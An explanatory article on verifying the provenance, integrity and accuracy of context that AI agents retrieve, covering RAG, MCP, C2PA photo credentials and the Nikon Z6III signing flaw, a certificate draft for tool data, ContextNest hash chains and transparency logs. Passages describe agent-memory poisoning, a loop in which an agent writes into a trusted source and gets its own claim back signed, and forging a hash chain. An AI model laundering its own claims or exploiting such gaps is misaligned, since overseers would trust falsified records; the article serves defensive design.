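# Trust in retrieved AI context: how to verify that a shared view of the world is accurate enough to build on

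## What an AI relies on when it uses retrieved information

A language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large body of text during training and then stops learning. On its own, it has no access to a company's internal files or yesterday's news, so developers build systems that fetch outside text when a user asks a question and add it to the model's input. This text is called *retrieved context*. Someone else wrote it, a database stored it, and a search program selected it. The model receives any error or forgery introduced at these steps in the same form as correct text.

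Trusting retrieved context requires establishing whether the text comes from its apparent source, whether anyone has changed it, and whether it is accurate enough for the decision that will be based on it. Cryptographers have good tools for checking the first two. Accuracy is harder to establish, because a statement can be false even when its source is genuine and nobody has changed it.

### How outside text reaches a model

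The standard design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model as evidence. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the usual form. Software first extracts the text from the documents, splits it into passages called chunks, and uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, the database returns the chunks with the nearest vectors, and the system pastes them into the prompt. The language model plays no part in this search and writes its answer from whatever it receives.

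Many systems add a search for exact words, which handles product codes and proper names better, and a second program that reorders the results. Every step can lose information. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that cutting text at a fixed length splits it mid-thought, and that the designer decides where to cut before anyone has asked a question. In the newer systems that the review calls agentic, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

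With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude determines from the prompt when to search, and Anthropic's service runs the search and returns the results. This cycle can repeat many times within one request. In recent versions, Claude can also write code that filters the results before they enter its context, so some results may never reach the model.

A search is one kind of tool call. A model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a structured request, for instance for a customer's order history. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to files, databases, search engines and other services. Its use has grown fast, and *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to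 November 23, 2026. MCP standardizes the connection but does not ensure the quality of the data that passes through it. Its specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that a connected agent may still retrieve incomplete evidence or reason from stale records if the data carries no signs of its age, authority or origin.

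Agents also read text that they or other agents wrote earlier. An agent with memory saves notes after each session and searches them before the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through such memory, models this with two equations. After session *t*, the store is *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ), where *τ*ₜ is what happened in the session and *U* is the memory software's update, such as extracting facts or merging them with old ones. Before session *t*, the system fetches *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *ρ* is a search of the store for material relevant to the user's request *x*ₜ, and adds the result to the request. A remark from session 1 can therefore turn up in session 50, after 49 updates to the store. The remaining route is messages between agents. Under Agent2Agent, an open standard that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, an agent publishes a card listing what it can do, and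 other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it without a human in between. Version 1.0, from March 2026, added signed cards, but the signature doesn't cover the accuracy of what the agent later reports.

Text from all of these routes reaches the model in a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the model cannot reliably determine which source a passage came from. Any check on origin therefore has to happen largely outside the model, before the text goes in.

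### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different result. If someone records a document's hash in March and gets the same hash in December, the text hasn't changed. But anyone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can change the text without detection. Some document stores therefore include each version's hash in the next version, so that changing an old version would also change the hash of every later one.

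A *digital signature* ties data to a key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the data's hash with the secret key to produce a value that anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this data. It does not show whether the key belongs to the person named, whether a thief has copied it, or whether the signer understood the subject.

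A *commitment* binds its publisher to one version of a document without revealing it. In the simplest kind, the publisher hashes the document together with a long random number and publishes only the hash. Later the publisher reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that nothing has changed. The random number prevents outsiders from finding the secret by hashing every possible value, which would take only a moment if the secret were a whole-dollar sum between $1 and $10,000. An operator can also commit to a whole search index and later show that a search ran on the index as it stood when the commitment was published. Neither kind of commitment shows that the information is correct.

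### Six questions about a refund limit

Imagine a furniture retailer whose support desk runs on an AI agent. A customer wants $400 back for a damaged table. The agent searches the company's documents, finds a passage stating that support may refund up to $500 without a manager, and pays. Whether it was right to rely on that passage breaks down into six questions:

1. Who said it?
2. Has anyone altered it?
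3. Was the search that found it fair?
4. Is it true?
5. Is it still true?
6. Did the answer really use it?

The passage may come from the finance department, which sets the limit, or from a trainee's notes or an angry customer's e-mail filed in the same collection. A signature from finance establishes the source, provided the key really belongs to finance. A source label isn't enough, because it may be wrong. When developers give Claude their own documents through Anthropic's *Search results* feature, each citation carries the source and title that the developer entered, so a mislabelled document produces a mislabelled citation. Comparing the document's hash with the one that finance signed would reveal whether someone had altered the text, for example by changing $500 to $5,000.

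Now suppose the collection also holds a policy for trade customers with a limit of $2,000, and a superseded one with a limit of $300. All three documents are authentic and unaltered. Which one the agent gets depends on distances between vectors. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) calls this step "the primary decision-making component of a RAG system". A search is fair in the narrow sense if it returns what the stated method yields on the whole collection, without additions or omissions. Such a search can still fetch the trade policy, because vector distance measures resemblance rather than whether a rule applies to this customer. It may also fetch the right sentence but miss the next one, "except clearance items", because the text was split into chunks at that point.

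Finance may also have typed 500 where the directors had agreed on 50. Every check so far would pass. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, write this down as a set of implications that fail: from the fact that a system has admitted a claim to its store, or authenticated its source, or found it supported under its own evidence rules, it does not follow that the claim is true. Nor does missing support make a claim false. To find the typing error, somebody has to compare the document with something outside it, here the minutes of the directors' meeting. (A refund limit is an easy case. It is true because certain people decided it, and one can ask them. Claims about the health of a supplier or the cause of a fault offer no such shortcut.)

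Information can also be *stale*, meaning that it was correct when somebody recorded it but no longer is. If finance cuts the limit to $200 on December 1 and nobody updates the document, the hash still matches and the signature is still valid. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes the usual freshness signal in search, which compares a document's publication time with how recent an answer the query calls for. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, though, because a help page from last week can repeat the old limit and a policy from 2023 may still be in force.

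Finally, the agent may have produced "$500" from its training or an earlier conversation, and cited the policy without using it. Tang and colleagues stress that an accurate citation cannot establish that the cited passage caused the answer, because it may only supply a source for something the model already contained. Their remedy is to remove or contradict the evidence and see whether the answer changes. The retailer could put $350 into a test copy of the policy and ask again. If the agent still approves the $400, it did not rely on the policy.

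### Authentic records and reliable ones

Archivists faced this problem long before computers. Diplomatics, the study of the form and origin of documents, grew out of seventeenth-century efforts to tell genuine charters from forged ones, and the archival scholar Luciana Duranti applied its concepts to electronic records. Her paper *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) defines a record as *authentic* when it is the document it claims to be, and *reliable* when it can stand for the facts it is about. For example, an official can treat a reliable certificate of citizenship as the fact that the person is a citizen. Reliability depends only on how complete the record's form is (it needs at least a date and a signature) and how much control there was over the procedure that produced it. A memo that a manager signs and routes through the records office carries more weight in court than the same memo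 sent straight to an employee's e-mail address, although both are originals.

Proving authenticity adds nothing to reliability. An electronic message written hastily and without any procedure does not become reliable when a machine seals or time-stamps it, and Duranti thought that the designers of the 1990s were protecting the integrity of records that were not worth protecting. In a later article, *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (2001), she classed the digital signature as a seal, despite its name, because it is added after the record is complete and is used to verify the record's origin and integrity.

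A retrieval system can preserve whatever reliability finance gave the refund policy, but it can hardly add any. Duranti does mention copies that had a standing their originals lacked, because Roman municipal officials had transcribed private agreements into public registers under a public procedure. Pasting a passage into a prompt involves no such procedure. In Duranti's account, even a record that is both reliable and authentic is only *presumed* true, and a careful clerk with a complete form can still write down the wrong number. It therefore helps to distinguish a *faithful record*, which correctly shows who said what and when, from a *trustworthy record*, which is a faithful record whose content is also accurate and current enough for the decision at hand.

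Computer security has mostly used "integrity" to mean that nobody can change data after a stated moment without the change being detectable. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, extends the word to the accuracy, completeness and quality of data from the moment of collection onward, and argues that AI systems need controls that keep their data connected to the facts. Their second essay, *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), divides integrity into the quality of what enters a system, the correctness of processing, the correctness of storage, and whether information flows only where people would expect it to. They write that "encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors", and their examples support the wider definition. A single mistaken command set off Facebook's global outage in 2021, and a faulty sensor in the Boeing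 737 MAX fed wrong data to the flight controls. Nobody had tampered with anything in either case, and a hash of the sensor reading would have matched.

They are right about what agents need, but stretching the word "integrity" causes a practical problem. A product can offer integrity in the narrow sense, which software can test in milliseconds, and a buyer may think it means the wide sense. The six questions are clumsier than a single term, but each has its own check.

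### When a claim is accurate enough

No check makes a claim certain, and most decisions do not need certainty. Suppose a claim is true with probability *p*, acting on it when it is false causes a loss of *L*, and a conclusive check takes resources worth *c*. Acting without the check has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. The check removes that loss, so it is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* exceeds *c*.

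Suppose a refund limit is 97% likely to be right, and a call to finance to check it takes $50 of people's time. If the agent is paying one customer and a wrong limit would mean overpaying by $100, the expected loss is $3, so the call isn't worth making. If the retailer lets the agent use the same limit for the next hundred refunds, with the same overpayment on each, the possible loss *L* is $10,000 and the expected loss is 0.03 × $10,000 = $300, so the call is worth making. The evidence for the limit hasn't changed, but with more money at stake, skipping the call makes sense only if the limit is at least 99.5% likely to be right (1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the $50 call).

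This rule assumes that the check is conclusive. If a check catches only a share *d* of false claims, the rule compares *d*(1 − *p*)*L* with *c*. Verifying a signature costs almost nothing, so it is nearly always worth doing under this rule. But if forgery accounts for one error in ten, verifying the signature only reduces the expected loss from $300 to $270. The rule also needs a value for *p*, which people often guess. Checking a random sample of the collection by hand gives a better estimate.

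Information needs to be only as precise as the decision requires. With $400 at stake, the agent would make the same decision whether the limit was $450 or $500, but a limit of $350 would change it. The agent therefore needs to know only that the limit is at least $400. This is the *load-bearing claim*, the claim that would change the decision if it were false.

Larger tasks depend on many claims, and small doubts about each add up quickly. If a task depends on *n* independent claims, each true with probability *p*, the probability that all of them are true is *pⁿ*. For 100 claims at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability falls below 50% at the 69th claim, and being 95% sure of all 100 would require each to be about 99.95% certain. These figures depend heavily on the claims being independent. If all 100 come from one database that is either entirely right or, with a 1% chance,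 entirely wrong, there is a 99% chance that they are all true, and a conclusive check on any one of them shows whether the other 99 are true.

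## Signed photographs: what Content Credentials prove

Some cameras now sign each photograph as they save it, using the *Content Credentials* standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. The standard deals with the first two of the six questions about the refund limit: who said it, and whether anyone has altered it.

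### From the shutter to the trust list

Suppose the furniture retailer's customer photographs the damaged table with a C2PA-enabled camera and sends the picture along with the request for $400. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes roughly what happens inside the camera:

1. The camera writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as the make of the camera, the time and a thumbnail.
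2. It computes a hash of the image data and stores this as one more assertion, which ties the record to this picture and no other.
3. It lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with its secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a *manifest* and embeds the manifest in the image file.

If the customer then crops the picture, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard therefore writes a second manifest with a new hash and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history. The program may remove some older assertions, such as a location that would endanger a source, but it must record the removal. It must not remove the list of edits or the hash.

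A *certificate* links the key to a name. It is a small file in which a certification authority states whose key it is and signs that statement. A higher authority may have certified the first one, and so on up to a root. The photograph carries the signer's certificate and any intermediate ones, while the checking software keeps its own *trust list* of accepted roots. C2PA publishes such a list, which is open to any organization that runs an authority and meets the coalition's certificate policy (C2PA, 2025). The press standards body IPTC keeps a separate list of news publishers, including the BBC and AFP. Its certificates confirm which organization signed but are not an assessment of its editorial position.

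Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, defines three grades of manifest. A manifest is *well-formed* if it follows the format's rules. It is *valid* if the signature also verifies, the certificate was within its dates, and the check has not rejected the certificate as revoked (withdrawn by its issuer). It is *trusted* if the certificate also leads back to an accepted root. The software separately recomputes the picture's hash to check whether the image has changed since it was signed.

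In C2PA's trust model, "trusted" refers only to the signer's identity. C2PA leaves viewers to use that identity and whatever else they know to decide whether the assertions are true. The coalition's guiding principles also rule out value judgments about provenance data. The specification is only meant to establish that the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with.

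How far a certificate can be trusted also depends on how carefully someone examined the product that holds the key. C2PA says an administering authority vets the products in its conformance program. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk on the plans, explains that participants declare their own compliance in the first phase, because audits are complex and the organizers wanted to start quickly. An authority can review such a declaration without testing whether the camera can be fooled.

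### How a Nikon camera came to sign a pug in a cockpit

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera, which added C2PA signing to a Nikon product for the first time. Nikon aimed the signing service mainly at media organizations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken.

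The weakness was in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one picture. Horshack gave the camera a frame from a second Z6III that had no signing function, and the first camera signed the result, although it had captured no meaningful part of the image. Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Its public notice of September 5 did not describe the fault, but PetaPixel wrote in *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) that the multiple-exposure mode was almost certainly the cause. Later that month Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

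The cryptography had worked. The hash matched the file, and the signature came from a genuine key with a genuine certificate. But the signature falsely implied that the camera's own sensor had captured the scene, which the firmware evidently did not confirm before signing.

Nikon's first remedy, the suspension, stopped new users from installing certificates, but owners who already had one could keep signing pictures as long as they did not synchronize the camera with Nikon's cloud service. About two weeks later, Nikon e-mailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Genuine photographs signed with those certificates lost their proof of provenance, as did the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces the message, in which Nikon told users that the credentials on their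 pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Revocation only works if the verification software checks for it. C2PA's software kit contained code for this check, but PetaPixel reports that the available tools did not run it by default at the time, so Horshack's forgeries still passed unless someone forced the check. Horshack asked the developers of one widely available tool to change its default, which Nikon could not do itself.

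The standard also recommends that the signing device fetch a statement of its certificate's status and attach it to the picture. That would not have helped here, since a statement fetched before Nikon revoked the certificate would have shown it in good standing. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a time-stamp from a trusted authority lets software confirm that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired or been revoked. This protects photographers whose certificates expire, but if the camera was flawed from its first day, the forgeries also date from when the certificate was valid. To reject them, software needs the date from which the certificate was unreliable, which can be well before it was revoked.

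*Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, a commentary from heise online, argues that the practical damage was probably small because few people used the system. It also sensibly proposes that competing manufacturers test each other's firmware for such gaps before release. Repairs have taken a long time. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), and the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, does not mention the service.

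### A staged scene on a sound camera

Suppose the customer's camera has no such flaw, but the customer broke the table leg with a hammer before taking the picture. The manifest is well-formed, valid and trusted, and every assertion in it is true, including the time and the camera model. The hash matches, and nobody has revoked the certificate.

The retailer, however, wants to know whether the table was already broken when it arrived, and no assertion covers that. The customer made the claim in the e-mail, and the photograph makes it look well supported. Nikon could at least withdraw the certificates behind its false records, but this photograph has no false record to withdraw. It is authentic but poor evidence of what happened, a problem Duranti also found in sealed documents. The retailer needs evidence from outside the file, such as a picture the driver took at the door.

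A simpler trick is to photograph a screen or a print that shows a fake. According to the heise commentary, this does not defeat the system, because the credentials are meant to record who took a picture, where, when and with which device. A picture of the US president is much more credible if a well-known agency photographer took it in front of the White House than if an unknown person took it in a German village.

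This is a fair reply when the viewer knows something about the photographer. The photographer's reputation is then the main reason to believe the photo, and the signature makes it harder for anyone else to falsely claim the photographer's name. But the retailer knows nothing about its customer, who really was at home with the table. A missing name or location doesn't prove much either, because C2PA encourages developers to let people control which details they include.

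### When a missing credential means something

A forger can bypass Content Credentials by publishing a fake without them, as long as viewers are used to seeing pictures that have none.

The more genuine pictures carry credentials, the more likely it is that a picture without one is fake. Suppose that one in ten pictures is fake and that no fake carries a valid credential. If 2% of genuine pictures carry one, the chance that a picture without a credential is fake is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98), or 10.2%, barely above the original 10%. If a news agency signs 99% of its genuine pictures, then under the same assumptions the chance that an unsigned picture bearing its name is fake is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%. If a website removes the credentials from every upload, the chance returns to 10%, however many photographers signed their work.

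Content Credentials are easy to remove because the manifest is extra data in the file, which a program can discard without changing the picture. To make the manifest recoverable, C2PA lets a publisher store a copy in a repository and link it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a *fingerprint*, a value computed from the picture's appearance. Unlike a cryptographic hash, both are meant to survive resizing and recompression. That tolerance also helps attackers, who can alter one picture until its fingerprint matches another's, or copy a watermark onto a different image, so that a search returns a genuine manifest for the wrong picture. A recovered manifest is a useful lead for a person who can compare the two images, but it is weaker evidence than a matching hash.

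Newspapers crop and convert nearly every photograph before they print it. The edited file gets a new hash, but no hash can show that the cropped version fairly represents the original. For that, the viewer relies on the editing program's signed statement, so the program has to be as hard to manipulate as the camera. Open-source editors can hardly guarantee this, because users can freely change their code, so a strict trust list would tend to exclude them.

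Defenders of the standard can answer that it was built to supply evidence of origin, and that people judge better with such evidence than without it. Their argument is strong for organizations that control the whole chain. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organizations a system that issues certificates, applies trusted time-stamps and verifies the history of pictures from two of its camera models. An agency that equips its staff this way knows its photographers and can treat an unsigned picture as a reason to ask questions. But a retailer that accepts pictures from the public faces the situation in the 2% example.

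### Signing plain text

An AI system mostly reads text, and a text file has no obvious place for a manifest. Version 2.3 of the specification added a method that turns each byte of the manifest into one of Unicode's 256 *variation selectors*, invisible characters that normally choose between two forms of the preceding character. There is one selector for each possible byte, and they survive copying and pasting. According to the Docs.rs documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible. For source code and web pages, version 2.4 has separate methods that put the manifest in a comment block or in the page's HTML, as described in PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

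In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for them. They suspect that some of the urgency comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. They concede that the design is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text.

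Retrieval makes credentials harder to check because the signature and hash belong to a complete document, and retrieval systems cut documents into chunks. A 200-word passage from a signed policy contains at most a fragment of the manifest, and its hash doesn't match the one for the full document. A filter that deletes invisible characters, which a developer might install to block hidden instructions, would also delete the credential. Pictures also lose their credentials if the software passes only the pixels to the model.

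The software therefore has to check the signature when a document enters the collection, before splitting it into chunks. It can then store with every chunk which key signed the document, when, and under which root. This would improve on source labels that a developer types in by hand. But readers still have to trust the collection's records, because verifying a chunk requires the complete signed document.

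### Signing what a tool returns

Much of what an agent reads comes from databases and never existed as a document. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) proposes certificates for this kind of data. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. As an individual submission, the draft has no official standing, and it was due to expire on September 2, 2026.

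Bondar's concern is what the draft calls *semantic laundering*: data with no authority behind it gains authority by arriving through a trusted tool. For example, a reputable medical service may pass on a finding from a retracted study, and the agent treats it like any other result. Under the proposal, an authority for each field, such as pharmacology or court records, would audit the institutions that supply data and certify their keys. A separate program, the *provenance layer*, would stand between the agent and all its tools. It works as follows:

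1. The agent sends a query with a fresh random number.
2. The layer looks up the source in a registry and forwards the query.
3. The source signs a hash of the query, the response, the time, the random number and the agent's identity.
4. The layer verifies the signature and the certificate, records the exchange in a log, and delivers the response. If a check fails, it withholds the response.

Signing the query together with the response stops an attacker from presenting a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another, and the random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. Developers could adopt the scheme in three levels. Level 1 only logs which source supplied what, level 2 adds signatures, and level 3 adds a tamper-evident log and blocks every route around the layer. Bondar recommends level 1 for general information retrieval and level 3 for legal research and medical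 decision support.

The draft also describes a loop that signatures cannot detect. An agent that can write to a registered source can store a sentence there, query the source, and get its own sentence back with a valid institutional signature. Bondar searched a formal model of the system for this loop. The search covered 286 states without finding it when agents were barred from influencing the sources, but found it in three steps when that rule was removed. The simplest remedy is to give agents read-only access to the sources.

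The draft explicitly excludes wrong data from a registered source from its scope. Bondar argues that a program that judged content could not keep up with the volume, and that its "certified" label would become a way to make weak claims look credible. The second point also applies to the draft's own certificates. Under its rule, a response from source *s* in field *D* receives the weight *W*(*s*, *D*) if its certificate is valid, regardless of its content, and 0 otherwise. A typing error in a drug database would carry as much authority as the correct entries, and the finance department's mistaken $500 would pass at level 3. A developer who adopted the scheme would still need to estimate how often each source is wrong, using data that the certificate does not contain.

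## ContextNest: a document store with a tamper-evident history

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open specification for storing the documents that AI agents rely on. In its opening example, a purchasing agent approves a supplier because it meets the risk threshold in a company policy. Six months later, an auditor points out that the company had revised the threshold a year before the approval. The search index still held the old policy alongside the current one, and no record shows which version the agent read.

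The old policy was genuine and unaltered but stale, so the agent needed to know that a newer version existed. ContextNest keeps documents as text files in a folder called a *vault*, and each file has a header with its author, version number and status. Agents may read only published documents. A company can still use ordinary vector search, but only over the current published versions.

The lead author, Misha Sulpovar, works for PromptOwl, which makes the software, and has a financial interest in it. Sulpovar also designed and ran the experiments. The other three authors declare no financial interest.

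### Six properties and an approval rule

Sulpovar and colleagues call a document store *governed* if it has six properties:

1. *Provenance*: every version comes with its author and the times of its creation and last edit.
2. *Version identity*: a document's versions form a numbered sequence, and each entry in the access log points to exactly one of them.
3. *Integrity*: a checking procedure detects any later change to a published version's text, provenance or place in the sequence.
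4. *Deterministic selection*: the same query at the same point in the vault's history always returns the same documents.
5. *Traceability*: for every output of an agent, the log identifies exactly the versions that informed it.
6. *Temporal consistency*: software can rebuild, bit for bit, the set of versions that were current at any earlier point.

These properties would let the auditor look up which policy the purchasing agent read. The agent would probably not have read the old policy if the company had entered the new one as a new version of the same document. If an employee uploads it as a separate file instead, the vault holds two published policies, and both count as current. *GVD* (2026) describes software for this problem. It compares the rules in an incoming document with those in existing documents to find the family of versions it belongs to. It labels each pair of rules as a duplicate,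 a contradiction, a refinement or new knowledge, and sends only consequential changes to a human reviewer.

The log gives weaker evidence than the definition of traceability requires. Each entry contains the document's address, version and author, the times of the last edit and of the access, and the state of the vault at the time of access. This shows what the software delivered to the agent, but not whether the agent used it in its answer. For live data from other services, the basic design keeps only a hash of the result. An auditor can use the hash to confirm a copy that someone else kept, but can't recover the data from it. The specification adds a staging area that would keep such results for 30 days by default, but this was still to be implemented when the paper appeared.

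In governed mode, every new document starts as a draft, and a reviewer other than its author must approve it before agents can read it. Auditors call this separation of duties. The server enforces the rule whenever a program tries to change a document's status, so a modified app can't skip it.

However, the software defaults to "ungoverned" mode, in which it approves a new document as soon as someone creates it. According to the project's guide, PromptOwl's *Context Nest*, the tools that a connected agent uses to create or update documents also publish them automatically. An agent could therefore write a sentence into the vault and later retrieve it as a published document with valid hashes. Bondar found the same loop in the draft on certificates for tool data, and Bondar's remedy, read-only access for agents, would work here too.

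### Three versions of a refund policy

The integrity property rests on a *hash chain*, in which the hash of each version depends on the hash of the one before. For version *n*, the formula is

*H*ₙ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ₋₁ : *C*ₙ : *n* : *editor*ₙ : *time*ₙ)

where *C*ₙ is the hash of the version's content. Version 1 has no predecessor, so the fixed text "contextnest:genesis:v1" takes the place of the earlier hash. (To save space, the software stores most versions as a list of changes from the previous one, and *C*ₙ is then the hash of that list.)

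The furniture retailer's refund policy might have this history:

| Version | Limit | Editor | Date | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | Ana | March 4, 2024 | *H*₁, from the genesis text, *C*₁ and the details of version 1 |
| 2 | $500 | Ben | January 12, 2026 | *H*₂, from *H*₁, *C*₂ and the details of version 2 |
| 3 | $200 | Ana | December 1, 2026 | *H*₃, from *H*₂, *C*₃ and the details of version 3 |

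Suppose an employee changes the limit in version 2 from $500 to $5,000 so that an old payment of $4,000 looks authorized. The checking software recomputes *C*₂, finds that it differs from the stored value, and flags version 2 as altered. It would also detect a change to the date or the replacement of Ben's name with Ana's, because the name and date both go into *H*₂.

The vault as a whole has a similar chain. Each time someone publishes a document, the software adds a *checkpoint* that lists the version number and chain hash of every published document, along with the hash of the previous checkpoint. To see what agents could read on a given day, an auditor loads that day's checkpoint and rebuilds the versions it lists.

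### A forger who recomputes the hashes

A more careful employee could have hidden the change, because the formula contains no secret key and all its inputs are in the folder. After changing the limit, the employee could calculate a new *C*₂, use it to calculate a new *H*₂ and then a new *H*₃, and write all three over the old values. The checking software would repeat the same calculations, get the same results, and report that the history is intact.

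The forger also has to replace every checkpoint since January 12. PromptOwl's software includes a command that can do this by rebuilding the checkpoint log from the document histories, which is meant for when the log is lost or damaged. Another command deletes a document along with its history, so a later rebuild can't restore it. PromptOwl's newer guide lists both among the commands that need explicit consent to run in a script, which helps prevent accidents but doesn't stop a forger.

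Sulpovar and colleagues claim more than this in their threat model. They assume an attacker who can read and write the vault, including the version histories, and rely on the fact that a changed entry makes every later hash invalid, which holds only if the attacker leaves the later hashes alone. In their limitations section, they concede that someone with write access can modify both content and hashes, but they describe this as a limit on prevention, saying that the chain provides evidence of tampering but doesn't stop it. If the content and the hashes change together, though, no broken link remains, so the chain provides no evidence either.

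A better hash function wouldn't help, because the forger left behind exactly the files that the vault would contain if Ben really had entered $5,000 on January 12. A procedure that reads only those files returns the same result whether the history is genuine or forged. The integrity property, as the paper defines it, therefore fails against the attacker in the paper's threat model.

The chain still detects disk errors, edits by people who don't know about the hashes, and tampering by anyone who can change a document but not its history. The paper describes a planned test of six attack patterns and predicts that five will be detected every time "by construction". This prediction also assumes that attackers don't recompute any hashes.

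### Keeping a hash where the forger can't reach it

To detect the forgery, the auditor only has to write down *H*₃ on December 1 and compare it with the last hash in the forged chain, which will be different. *H*₃ covers all three versions because it depends on *H*₂, which depends on *H*₁. It doesn't cover version 4, so the auditor would need to record another hash for that. The comparison also can't reveal which version changed or what the original text was.

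The idea dates back to at least 1992, when Bayer, Haber and Stornetta argued in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that proving a document existed before a given moment requires causing an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. The time-stamping service Surety did this by publishing a single number in a newspaper ad. According to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, every bit of the number depended on every request Surety had received since 1995. A forger would have had to replace the printed copies in libraries and people's homes.

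A *transparency log* does the same job continuously. It is a public list that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) notes that the mechanism could log any kind of data, so the retailer could submit each new checkpoint hash from its vault.

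The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the *root*, remains. In a log of seven entries, proving that the fourth is present takes three other hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first pair, and one for the last three entries together. Anyone can combine these with the hash of the fourth entry and compare the result with the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. An auditor can also check that entries have only been added. If the auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries, combining it with the hash of the last three should produce the current root. The check fails if the operator has altered any of the first four entries.

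A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem open, so their design has to treat each log as a trusted third party. Later systems add *witnesses*, outside organizations that sign a log's root after checking that the log extends the one whose root they last signed. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can show that a log has only grown, but detecting two conflicting logs takes several.

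*Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working directory of encryption keys, built by Valsorda, whose users accept a root only if two of three named witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of the three witnesses share at least one member, so an operator can get two conflicting logs accepted only if some witness signs both. But Valsorda's organization, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the witnesses. A dishonest Geomys could in principle sign both logs itself and get a different outside witness to sign each, without either knowing about the other log. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this. For the same reason, the retailer should not count its own witness toward the minimum.

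Somebody also has to read the log. Valsorda calls such logs useless without monitoring, because a witness checks only that the list has grown properly and doesn't read the entries. Witnesses would still sign a log that contained a false refund limit. A proof that an entry is in the log also doesn't show that it is the latest version. On December 2, a server could present the $500 version with a valid proof, and the agent would rely on an outdated limit, like the purchasing agent with its old threshold. To prevent this, the software has to require a recently signed root and search the log for newer versions.

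At least one agent memory system already works this way. Vortx AI, a small vendor, reports a log of 1.73 million entries with four independent witnesses, the most up-to-date of which was 76 entries behind. An operator could still rewrite the latest 76 entries without contradicting any witness's record.

### What the model itself can check

All of these checks run in software outside the model. If that software adds a line saying the document is verified, the model receives it as more text, and anyone who can write into the prompt can write the same line. Labels do have some influence. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a test in which a warning that stored context came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. AAIF calls this a large improvement but a terrible security boundary.

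A signature on the notes an AI assistant wrote in earlier sessions can't prove to the assistant that nobody has tampered with them if the person storing the notes holds the key, since that person could edit a note and sign it again. The key would have to sit where the assistant's software can use it but the person can't extract it. Several people who are unlikely to conspire could each hold a key, so that a forgery would need a majority of them. Or the software could record the notes' hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, where backdating an entry means redoing the computing work for every block since then.

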